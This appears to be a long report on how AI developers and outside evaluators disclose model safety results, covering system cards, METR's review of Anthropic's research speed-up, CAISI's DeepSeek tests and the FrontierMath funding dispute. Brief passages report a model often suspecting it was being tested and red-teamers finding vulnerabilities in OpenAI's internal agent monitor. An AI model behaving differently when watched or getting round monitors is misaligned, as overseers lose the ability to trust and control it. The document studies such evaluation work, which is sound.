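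Google did not publish a full safety report for Gemini 3.5 at launch. It presented the Gemini 3.5 models at its developer conference in May 2026 (Fast Company Middle East, *Google DeepMind's Tulsee Doshi says AI's next phase depends on user trust*, 2026) and published a short model card that month (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, 2026). The larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was still not public when The Decoder wrote about its delays that summer, so no report on it was due. For an earlier flagship, Google had published a separate document on severe risks (Google, *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, 2025).

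Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 3.5 Flash resembles OpenAI's about GPT-4.1. Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most generally capable model, and found that it reached none of the company's danger thresholds. It argued that 3.5 Flash was therefore unlikely to reach them either. Google handled this clearly better than OpenAI handled GPT-4.1, because it made the argument in a published card and had released its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) three months earlier.

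But the results table in the same card weakens the argument. Gemini 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro 76.2% to 70.3% on command-line tasks and 83.6% to 78.2% on multi-step work with tools, although 3.1 Pro did better on academic questions. The best model overall may therefore not be the best at skills that matter in a cyberattack. Google ran extra cyber tests on 3.5 Flash and concluded that it was below the threshold, but the card does not include the scores.

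OpenAI now publishes short documents for some lesser releases. In November 2025 it added the *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) to the existing GPT-5 card, explaining that the safeguards were largely the same. It gave a new voice model its own card, the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). OpenAI could have answered much of the criticism of GPT-4.1 with an addendum like the one for GPT-5.1, which would have taken little work.

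### The count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis published a much broader count, covering 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, 31 of the models (3.6%) had a published safety-test result that the researchers could match to the specific model. Only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch, and the other 22 got theirs afterwards. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had statements too general to count.

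According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a result counted only if it was a number or a substantive conclusion about something like harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general assurance that the company had tested the model did not count, and a result for a main model did not count for its other sizes. A company that tested its main model and released it in six sizes would get credit for one release in six. For this reason, SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the companies by their percentages. This strict rule makes sense for someone who wants to know about a particular download, but the 3.6% probably understates how often these companies report on their main models.

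SemiAnalysis counted only safety tests, so its figures don't show how well the companies document their capability scores. It also measured what the companies published, not what they tested, as Baptista stresses in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, evaluated 15 models from three companies in 2025 but anonymises most of the results it reports.

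SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. The American figure is very likely higher, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish cards for most of their major models. But a count by the same rule would also include many minor releases. For example, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini would count as two releases without a system card at launch. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, which is true whether or not different sizes of a model are counted separately.

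### A system card without a release

Anthropic did the reverse of what Google and xAI had done when, on 7 April 2026, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not releasing to the public. Mowshowitz could think of only one earlier model that a developer had at first withheld in this way, OpenAI's GPT-2. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to cybersecurity firms through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

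Publishing this early gave software companies time to look for flaws, governments time to prepare, and critics time to dispute Anthropic's conclusions before the public had access to a model of this class. The card for the next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came nine weeks later. On 23 June the Trump administration was still debating how best to release those two because of safety and security concerns, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

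The obvious drawback is that most readers could not try the model themselves. A company can also gain publicity from a model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell, without any customers who might find it disappointing. But these are reasons to ask for more detail, as Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser shows. Mythos Preview produced a fully working attack in 72% of attempts, against about 1% for Anthropic's previous model. It nearly always used the same two bugs, which Firefox's makers had since fixed, and when Anthropic removed them the figure fell to 4.4%. Readers who knew only the 72% figure would have greatly overestimated what the model could do to an up-to-date browser.

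### Models in internal use

Staff usually work with a model before its public release, and some risks begin then. The model may have access to the company's code, thieves may try to steal it, and it may help build its successor. xAI tested Grok 4.5 on 29 tasks from its own engineers' work, such as debugging the systems that train its models, to see how far Grok could automate the development of new versions of itself. A high score on such a test matters from the day the engineers start to rely on the model, but xAI published the result after launch.

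The case for a public report is weaker while a model is in internal use than at release. Customers have no decision to make yet, while rivals would learn what the company is about to sell. It is also often unclear when to publish, because staff may use several checkpoints of the same model. The people who can act are the company's board and security staff, and governments. A confidential notice to a government body, sent when a model with dangerous capabilities becomes widely available inside the company, would reach most of them while revealing less to rivals.

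The public could get its account later, in the system card, along with the date when internal use began. That date would be very easy to publish and would show how long the company had relied on the model before outsiders knew about it. Publishing these details in the system card would not help with a model that is never released. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes one possible future in which a Chinese equivalent of Mythos is confined to laboratories and ministries, and everyone else hears only rumours.

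### Methods announced before the test

Developers also make public claims about models that only their own staff can use. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its score of 35 out of 42 was enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists had graded the proofs for OpenAI. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of Gemini, whose proofs the Olympiad's coordinators had graded.

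Some of the dispute that followed was about courtesy. The organisers had wanted AI companies to delay their announcements so that the students could enjoy the attention, and accounts conflicted on how long OpenAI was supposed to wait. The disagreement about method lasted longer. OpenAI had not told the public beforehand which system it would enter, how much computing power the system could use or how it would choose which answers to submit.

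The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on Mastodon that he would not comment on self-reported competition results unless the company had disclosed its method before the competition. His reason supports requiring every developer to do so, though he did not demand that. He imagined a human team whose leader gives the students days instead of hours, lets them work together, submits only their best answers, and quietly withdraws if none are good. Students who would have won no medal under the usual rules might then win gold.

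Companies can mislead the public by staying quiet about failures, even if every result they announce is honest. Suppose five companies each enter a system with a 20% chance of gold, and each announces its result only if it wins gold. The chance that the public hears of at least one gold medal is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. People who heard only about the successes would think these systems were far more reliable than they are. If all five companies had announced their entries beforehand, people could count the failures too.

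A useful notice would name the system, its tools, its limits on time and computing, the number of attempts, how it selects answers and who the graders are. It would also commit the company to publishing the result, whatever it is. Such a notice takes a page or two, but companies rarely volunteer one, probably because it would make a failure public. A company that wants to keep its method secret during the contest could give the organisers a dated copy to release afterwards.

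Advance notice of a test works best when the questions don't exist yet, as with an upcoming Olympiad. With a public benchmark, a developer can run the test, look at the score and only then announce that it plans to run it. Advance notice is much less useful for these tests unless someone else controls access to the questions.

### Whether full reports slow releases

The objection that full reports cause delay or carelessness is serious, because developers already rush. According to TechCrunch, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave safety testers. In December 2024 OpenAI published a safety report with benchmark results from a different version of the model than the one it released. Anthropic was not preparing a public release of Mythos Preview, but Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who helped draft the model's card, still wrote that he would have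 pushed for somewhat different language in places "with more time to tinker on this".

The delay need not be long, because much of the writing can start before the last results are in. If a model family lasts six to nine months before something better replaces it, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate, an extra week is about 3–4% of its life. The week may matter more than that when rivals are close. Grok 4.5 came out on the same day that OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available, and neither company would have wanted to be a week behind.

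One compromise is a short report at launch and a full one later. Google did roughly this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it worked badly because the short report was three weeks late, contained little about safety and gave no date for the full one. A better short report would come out on release day with the results of the dangerous-capability evaluations, the exact version tested, the main settings and a date for the full report, perhaps 30 days later. Without a date, work on the next model can delay the full report. Outside testers could similarly confirm the basic facts at release and publish their careful findings afterwards, as a commenter on Mowshowitz's blog suggests.

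Templates would also save time, especially for minor updates, but developers can overuse them. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card under nine headings and to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card under two more, so a reader needs three documents to understand one model. When Google promised one full report per model family, Bankston warned that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave quite differently from the model they came from. So a developer can safely reuse its description of a test, but it should rerun the important tests on each new version.

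A developer that publishes on time may still have rushed its conclusions. STREAM therefore asks developers to state how much time they had to interpret the results before deployment, which takes one sentence. Readers could then give less weight to a reassuring conclusion that the safety team reached in two days. Outsiders could rarely check the figure, but the company's staff would know if it was false. Disclosure also gives developers a reason to allow their testers more time if publishing a short period would embarrass them.

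## Who should publish

A developer has its results before anyone else and can publish them soonest, but it also gains the most from a good score. Other organisations have less to gain. Most of them also know less, need the developer's permission to learn more, or take longer to report:

| Publisher | What it alone knows | Access it needs | Interest in the result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every setting, every test it left out, and its unreleased models | None, except to other people's private tests | Sales, investment, and freedom to release the model | Release day or earlier |
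| Private evaluator | How the company's public claims compare with its internal evidence | Early or internal access, by invitation | Future invitations, donations or fees, and its own views on AI risk | Release day for a short test, months for a review |
| Government institute | Results from its own private tests, and sometimes secret information about threats | An agreement for unreleased models, nothing for open-weight ones | National industry and security policy | Weeks to months, or release day with early access |
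| Benchmark owner | The private questions, and how many models did under one setup | The model, and a promise not to keep the questions | Funding and attention for its benchmark | Release day with early access |
| Outside researcher | Usually only what its own experiments show | An ordinary account or published data | Reputation, which favours surprising findings | Days for a reanalysis, a year or more for a trial |

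### Developers

Since a developer profits from good results, one might expect it to exaggerate its numbers. On at least one test, developers mostly haven't. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with the score from its own runs:

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
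|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The close agreement is reassuring because even the method of extracting answers can change a GPQA score by several points.

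The published Mistral score came from another tester, and Mistral endorsed it. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch's. If over- and underestimates were equally likely, six or more of the seven would be too high about one time in 16, so this is weak evidence of a slight upward bias.

Epoch's significance test could easily miss such a bias. Its standard errors of two to three points probably come mostly from which questions happen to be in the benchmark. But the developers used the same questions, so that variation cancels out when the scores are compared. The test would therefore treat a real difference of two or three points, perhaps from a better prompt, as noise. It does, however, rule out gross inflation of these eight scores.

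Epoch's comparison covers only one benchmark and one model per developer, as Epoch acknowledges. The benchmark, GPQA, is also easy to report honestly, because it needs no elaborate harness and anyone with an account can rerun it and notice an inflated score. Outsiders can't rerun an internal test, such as the hallucination test on which OpenAI changed Astra's score twice in two days. Epoch's method can't detect contamination either, because a model that has memorised the answers will score too high in Epoch's runs as well. Nor can it reveal results that a developer chose not to publish.

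### The terms of an outside evaluation

Private evaluators such as METR can check claims about unreleased models and internal data, but only on terms the developer accepts. Readers who don't know those terms can't tell how much to trust a favourable report.

An evaluator may get the same model as customers, a version that refuses less, or an unreleased model together with its private reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the AI agents that companies use internally, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. Without the reasoning, Apollo Research could not have found that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was being tested.

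Time matters because an evaluator with three days and one with three months can both truthfully report that they found no problem. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. They might well have missed some of these if they had only had a few days.

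METR can report quickly on a single model. It published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, thirteen days before OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available. Reviewing a company's argument takes longer. METR reviewed the conclusions about automated research in Anthropic's February and August risk reports, and published each review at least nine weeks after the report it covered.

Developers usually also read an evaluator's report before publication to remove secrets. The harm depends on what they remove and whether the evaluator may tell readers about it. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its public report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. None of this affected METR's conclusions. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR stated that it had pointed out every redaction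 important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers can't distinguish a trivial redaction from one that hides the main evidence.

Control over publication matters most, because if a developer can block reports, readers will see mainly the favourable ones. The developer and the evaluator should therefore agree before the work starts that the evaluator will publish its conclusions, whatever they are.

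### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

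METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders could hardly have reached this conclusion alone. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the data included three internal models better than anything Anthropic had released. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the internal models made that argument untenable.

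Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, describe its access, and say whether its findings depended on redacted material.

The main evidence left in the public version is the trend in Anthropic's own variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Most of its alternative analyses also gave estimates near two, but the full range was 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks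 than its rivals' are.

The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, by a different method. He argued that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that the trend is flatter after allowing for that jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that Anthropic had redacted METR's main reasons for its conclusion and left only the benchmark trend public. METR did say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. So the public evidence supports some acceleration, but a reader who believes in a doubling is relying largely on METR's judgement.

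There are good reasons to trust that judgement. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Mowshowitz points out that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming its own view. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own, though he accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check. But METR needs companies to keep inviting it, which gives it a reason to be gentle, and it exists to warn people about AI risk, which could make it too ready to see danger. Readers can't tell from a redacted report whether either incentive influenced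 the result.

### What METR found in the August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI enables the company to make two years' worth of progress in one. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

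The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader would have wanted to know that the estimate was so close to the threshold. Someone had to compare the public report with the private one to find this out, because more detail about the benchmarks wouldn't have revealed it. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR the private version and letting it publish the criticism. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build next and its overall rate of progress.

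METR (2026) had already judged in the spring that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey it cited was too small and poorly framed to be much evidence. The February report also relied heavily on other non-public material. METR had seen some of it through other projects but, as it explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. An evaluator's report should state whether it covers that question, because readers may otherwise assume that the evaluator approved the omissions.

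### Audit Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard way to report such terms. An Audit Card states who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, and what access, time, computing power and money they had. It also states how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. It can be a separate document or a section of a system card.

Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators, and gave up to two points for each feature. Seven reports stated what access or resources the evaluators had, and none earned more than one point for it. Only three, all from developers, disclosed anything about how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and these mostly described the people hired for human baselines. Every report by METR and the UK AI Security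 Institute, the organisations whose independence mattered most, got zero on this feature.

METR's November assessment did much better because it disclosed its staffing, dates, payment, access and redactions. A full Audit Card would also have stated which changes would make the findings obsolete. None of the 20 earlier reports did this. Such a statement would be useful for an estimate of the pace of progress, which could be out of date within months.

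The cards take time to write, which is a problem for small teams testing a model just before release. Staufer and colleagues also accept that readers often can't verify what a card contains. The people they interviewed pointed out that companies give access voluntarily, so an evaluator that discloses awkward terms may worry that it won't be given access again. If every evaluator used the same form, none would stand out for asking to disclose its terms.

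### Government institutes

A government can test models from companies that invite no outside evaluators. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as NIST's AI centre was then called, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because the weights were open, CAISI could run the model on rented hardware without needing access from DeepSeek. It published the results on 1 May (CAISI, 2026).

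On the tests that DeepSeek had reported, its model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's scores show how much depends on the choice of tests:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public tasks (abstract reasoning) | 46 | 63 |
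| PortBench (translating software between languages) | 44 | 60 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 46 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 74 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90 | 91 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 72 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 94 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 92 |

A company could report only the last five rows, get every number right, and still leave readers thinking the two models are equally capable. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, so DeepSeek's reporting was accurate where CAISI checked it.

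This doesn't prove that DeepSeek hid bad results. PortBench is CAISI's private benchmark, and the ARC-AGI-2 tasks are not public either, so DeepSeek could hardly have reported those two scores itself. Its model may do better on public tests because of contamination or because its training prepared it for familiar kinds of questions. In either case, reporting public scores more carefully wouldn't correct the problem. Someone other than the developer has to keep private tests, and government institutes are well placed to do it. AAIMES Network also recommends that impartial outside bodies hold them.

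CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores, but it still had to decide how to combine them. It fitted a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model, and it gave each of five subjects equal weight. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than DeepSeek's model, on a scale where a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time.

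The weighting favours Opus because cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each rest on a single test but each count as much as the three mathematics tests together. In simple averages, Opus leads by 7.7 points if each subject has equal weight and by 4.8 if each test does. Both weightings are defensible, and readers can compare them because CAISI published the individual scores.

CAISI also has an interest in the result. It is part of the Department of Commerce, and its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek had a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks", with CAISI warning of national security dangers. The V4 report is more balanced. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and found it cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench, one of the tests where V4 fell furthest behind. The case would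 be stronger if an institute from another country ran similar private tests and got the same result.

Britain's AISI often works with unreleased models. In 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Staufer and colleagues graded both joint reports higher than any of METR's, though neither joint report received points for disclosing conflicts of interest or contracts. AISI's own reports include its Mythos Preview results and the study of token budgets by McFadyen and colleagues.

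The UK's AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer shares it, and Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. Governments can also change what their institutes do. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, according to NIST's list of the centre's work. A reader in another country may reasonably want more evidence than one government's findings.

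### Benchmark owners and the FrontierMath dispute

A benchmark owner can run every model in the same way on questions that nobody else has. ARC Prize did this for GPT-6 Astra on the day of its release, giving readers a score of 62.7% that they could compare with other models' scores. But benchmarks cost money, which often comes from developers, and Epoch AI handled this funding badly with FrontierMath.

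Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The best models then solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 25%. The same day, a new version of Epoch's paper disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

In January 2025 a contractor complained on LessWrong that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director at the time, admitted that Epoch should have been more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he wrote that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

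Epoch later published the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. For 50 of these, Epoch decided to give OpenAI the questions but not the solutions, so that an unusually low score on those 50 could reveal that a model had been trained on the others. Epoch also began to disclose OpenAI's ownership and access alongside the benchmark. These changes were improvements, though OpenAI could still pay mathematicians to solve the 50 questions.

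Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote in January 2025 that he believed OpenAI's score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch tested the released o3 in April, and it scored about 10%.

The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI released a different version of o3 from the one it tested in December, and it may have used a better harness or more computing power in that test. It also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The change of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. If the newer set contained all the old problems, a model that solved 45 of the original 180 and none of the others would still have scored 15.5%. More computing power could explain much of the rest, since McFadyen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in budget raised FrontierMath scores by 11.7 points on average.

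Both scores may therefore be accurate, but for different systems. Still, anyone who judged o3 by the December score would have expected the released model to do far better than it did in Epoch's test. The late disclosure of the funding also made the launch score harder for OpenAI and Epoch to defend, because people who learned in January about OpenAI's access had an obvious reason to suspect cheating. Epoch could have avoided much of this suspicion by refusing a contract that kept the funding secret.

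### Outside researchers

Outside researchers have the least access and usually the most freedom. Their trials come late, but they can reanalyse published data within days. Ord's objection to METR's estimate is one example. In another, the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check METR's explanations for Anthropic's smaller lead over other companies' trends. Rodriguez says he expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced.

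Neither of them could examine the evidence Anthropic had redacted. The usefulness of outside researchers therefore depends on what the other publishers release. Individual scores or transcripts help them far more than a summary does.

### A division of labour

The developer should publish the complete setup and the full list of tests it ran, because no one else can. It can also keep reporting its own scores on simple public benchmarks, where the GPQA check found little inflation and outsiders can easily catch any exaggeration. For tests that depend on a harness, the benchmark's owner should publish a score from a standard setup beside the developer's score, as ARC Prize does.

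A claim that a model is below a danger threshold usually rests on a company's internal evidence, so an outside evaluator should compare that evidence with what the company publishes and disclose the terms of its own work. Government institutes can add private tests and evaluate models from companies that don't invite outside evaluators. Independent researchers can check all of this work for mistakes if the companies, evaluators and institutes publish enough detail.

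People still disagree about how much of this work developers should keep doing themselves. Outside auditors could run every benchmark in a launch post, much as Euro NCAP has crash-tested cars since 1997. The developer would submit the model perhaps a week before release, and the auditor would publish results from a standard harness and, if the developer wished, from the developer's own harness. This would end comparisons between scores on 477 tasks and scores on 500. It would also add work before each release and change very little on a test like GPQA. It seems most worthwhile for tests of agents, where the harness matters most and independent results are scarcest.

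The dispute over redaction is harder to settle. McCandlish says Anthropic struck the right balance between letting others check METR's work and keeping sensitive information from rivals. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred this report to none, and he wants Congress to subpoena the full version. METR was involved because Anthropic invited it, and a company with more to hide could have chosen not to invite a reviewer. Some laws now require outside audits, which would take part of that choice away from developers.

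## What may be withheld, and how a claim can still be checked

Anthropic defended its redactions in METR's assessment as a way to keep sensitive information from rivals. Developers have several other reasons for leaving details out of a report, and each reason covers only some details:

| Reason | Details it can cover | Details it seldom covers |
|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | Questions and answers about weapons or cyberattacks, and ways around a model's safeguards | Number of questions and attempts, confidence intervals, grading method, human baseline |
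| Contamination of tests | Questions, answers, and transcripts that contain them | Subject and format of the questions, who wrote them and when, the scoring rule, the harness |
| Trade secrets | The harness's code, training methods, the model's size | Which tools, retries and limits the harness allowed, and the score with a public harness |
| National security | Unfixed weaknesses in systems people rely on, and secret information about threats | How much people helped the model, and who has checked the result |
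| Speeding up competitors | Research methods, and internal evidence about which ideas work | The overall conclusion, its uncertainty, and results for models already on sale |

An attacker can use a recipe or a working way around a safeguard, but can do almost nothing with the fact that a test had 33 questions or a margin of error of six points. One exception is a report that a certain kind of break-in costs $150 in computing, from which criminals learn that it is worth trying.

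A secret harness is fairly easy to deal with. The developer can keep the harness code private, also test the same model with a public harness, and publish both scores.

The argument for withholding details to protect the public from a faster race between developers is harder to judge. It covers many of the same details as trade secrecy, so outsiders can't tell whether a redaction is meant to protect the public or the company's sales. Almost any interesting finding about AI research would also help a competitor a little, so the argument could be used to withhold nearly all of them. A developer that relies on it should therefore expect more outside checking.

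Some reasons for withholding information are temporary. Test questions no longer need protection once their owner retires the benchmark, and details of a software flaw need much less once most people have installed the fix, but a recipe for a weapon stays dangerous. Developers could give the reason for each omission and, if the omission is temporary, say when they expect to publish.

### Partial solutions

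A developer that tests a model on sensitive questions can publish one of them in redacted form. Anthropic could have done this with one of the 33 private questions about biological weapons that it used to test Claude Opus 4, and included the model's answer and the grade to show how strict the grading was.

The developer picks the example, so if 11 of the 33 questions were badly written, it could still show a good one. One question drawn at random would be bad a third of the time, and five would include at least one bad question 89% of the time. But someone other than the developer would have to draw them, and the fault might be in the words the developer blacked out.

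For sensitive datasets, AAIMES Network recommends explaining how the evaluators created and validated the questions, and possibly adding synthetic examples (invented questions of the same kind). A good description would include who wrote the 33 questions, how many experts tried each one and how often they agreed on the answer. But even a sound procedure can leave wrong answers in the dataset. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified by having engineers read them, and no description of how the tasks were made would have revealed them. Synthetic examples may also be better written than the real questions.

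A held-out test set deals with contamination. It works like this:

1. The owner of a benchmark splits its questions at random into a public part and a private part.
2. It publishes the public part, so that anyone can judge the quality of the questions.
3. It tests each new model on both parts.
4. If the model does much better on the public questions, it has probably seen some of them, and the private score is the one to trust.

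Suppose a model gets 85% of 200 public questions right and 75% of 100 private ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or about 5 points. The 10-point gap is about twice that, which is just large enough to suggest contamination, whereas a 5-point gap would be too small.

Developers can also use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so AAIMES Network thinks owners must withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially. Evaluators still disagree about how large that share should be, and increasing it leaves outsiders less to inspect. The withheld questions stay private only if the developer doesn't keep them after a test on its servers, which is why ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5.

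AAIMES Network also distinguishes three levels of disclosure. Suppose an outside evaluator finds a way around a model's safeguards:

- The public learns that the safeguards failed, for what type of request, and roughly how much expert work it took.
- Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, also get the method, so that they can confirm it and look for the same fault in other models.
- The developer gets everything, including the exact prompts, so that it can fix the fault.

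This works well when an outsider runs the test. When the developer tests its own model, it alone decides what the public and the trusted bodies receive. Countries also disagree about whom to trust. A Chinese company is unlikely to send its most sensitive results to an American institute, or an American company to a Chinese one.

### Attestations and who checks them

McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers publish an attestation in place of dangerous details, which lets the public benefit from what a trusted body has seen. The attestation for the 33 questions might be that two biologists spent a week on them, found three wrong answers, and agreed that the test measures practical laboratory skill.

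McCaslin and colleagues would let developers use an attestation for any detail they reasonably believe should stay private. This flexibility is sensible because nobody can list every dangerous detail in advance, but it leaves the developer to decide what is reasonable.

The terms of access also limit what an outside body can tell readers. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally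 attests to it.

In this arrangement the company vouches for its inspector's findings, the reverse of what McCaslin and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI could keep an awkward fact out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI declined, and how this limits Apollo's own conclusions. That right is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing.

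Somebody should also check the body that attests. A second body, preferably from another country, could re-examine a sample of the withheld material. Readers can check whether the first body has ever published a conclusion its host disliked. The most reliable check comes later, when the material becomes public and everyone can see whether the attestation was accurate. This happened within about a month for one of OpenAI's results in mathematical physics.

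### What a machine-checked proof settles

The mathematical results that AI companies published in autumn 2026 are easier to verify than almost any benchmark score. Many come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can download the file and run the check without needing access to the model or having to trust the company.

On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve in the worst case. Both companies published Lean proofs.

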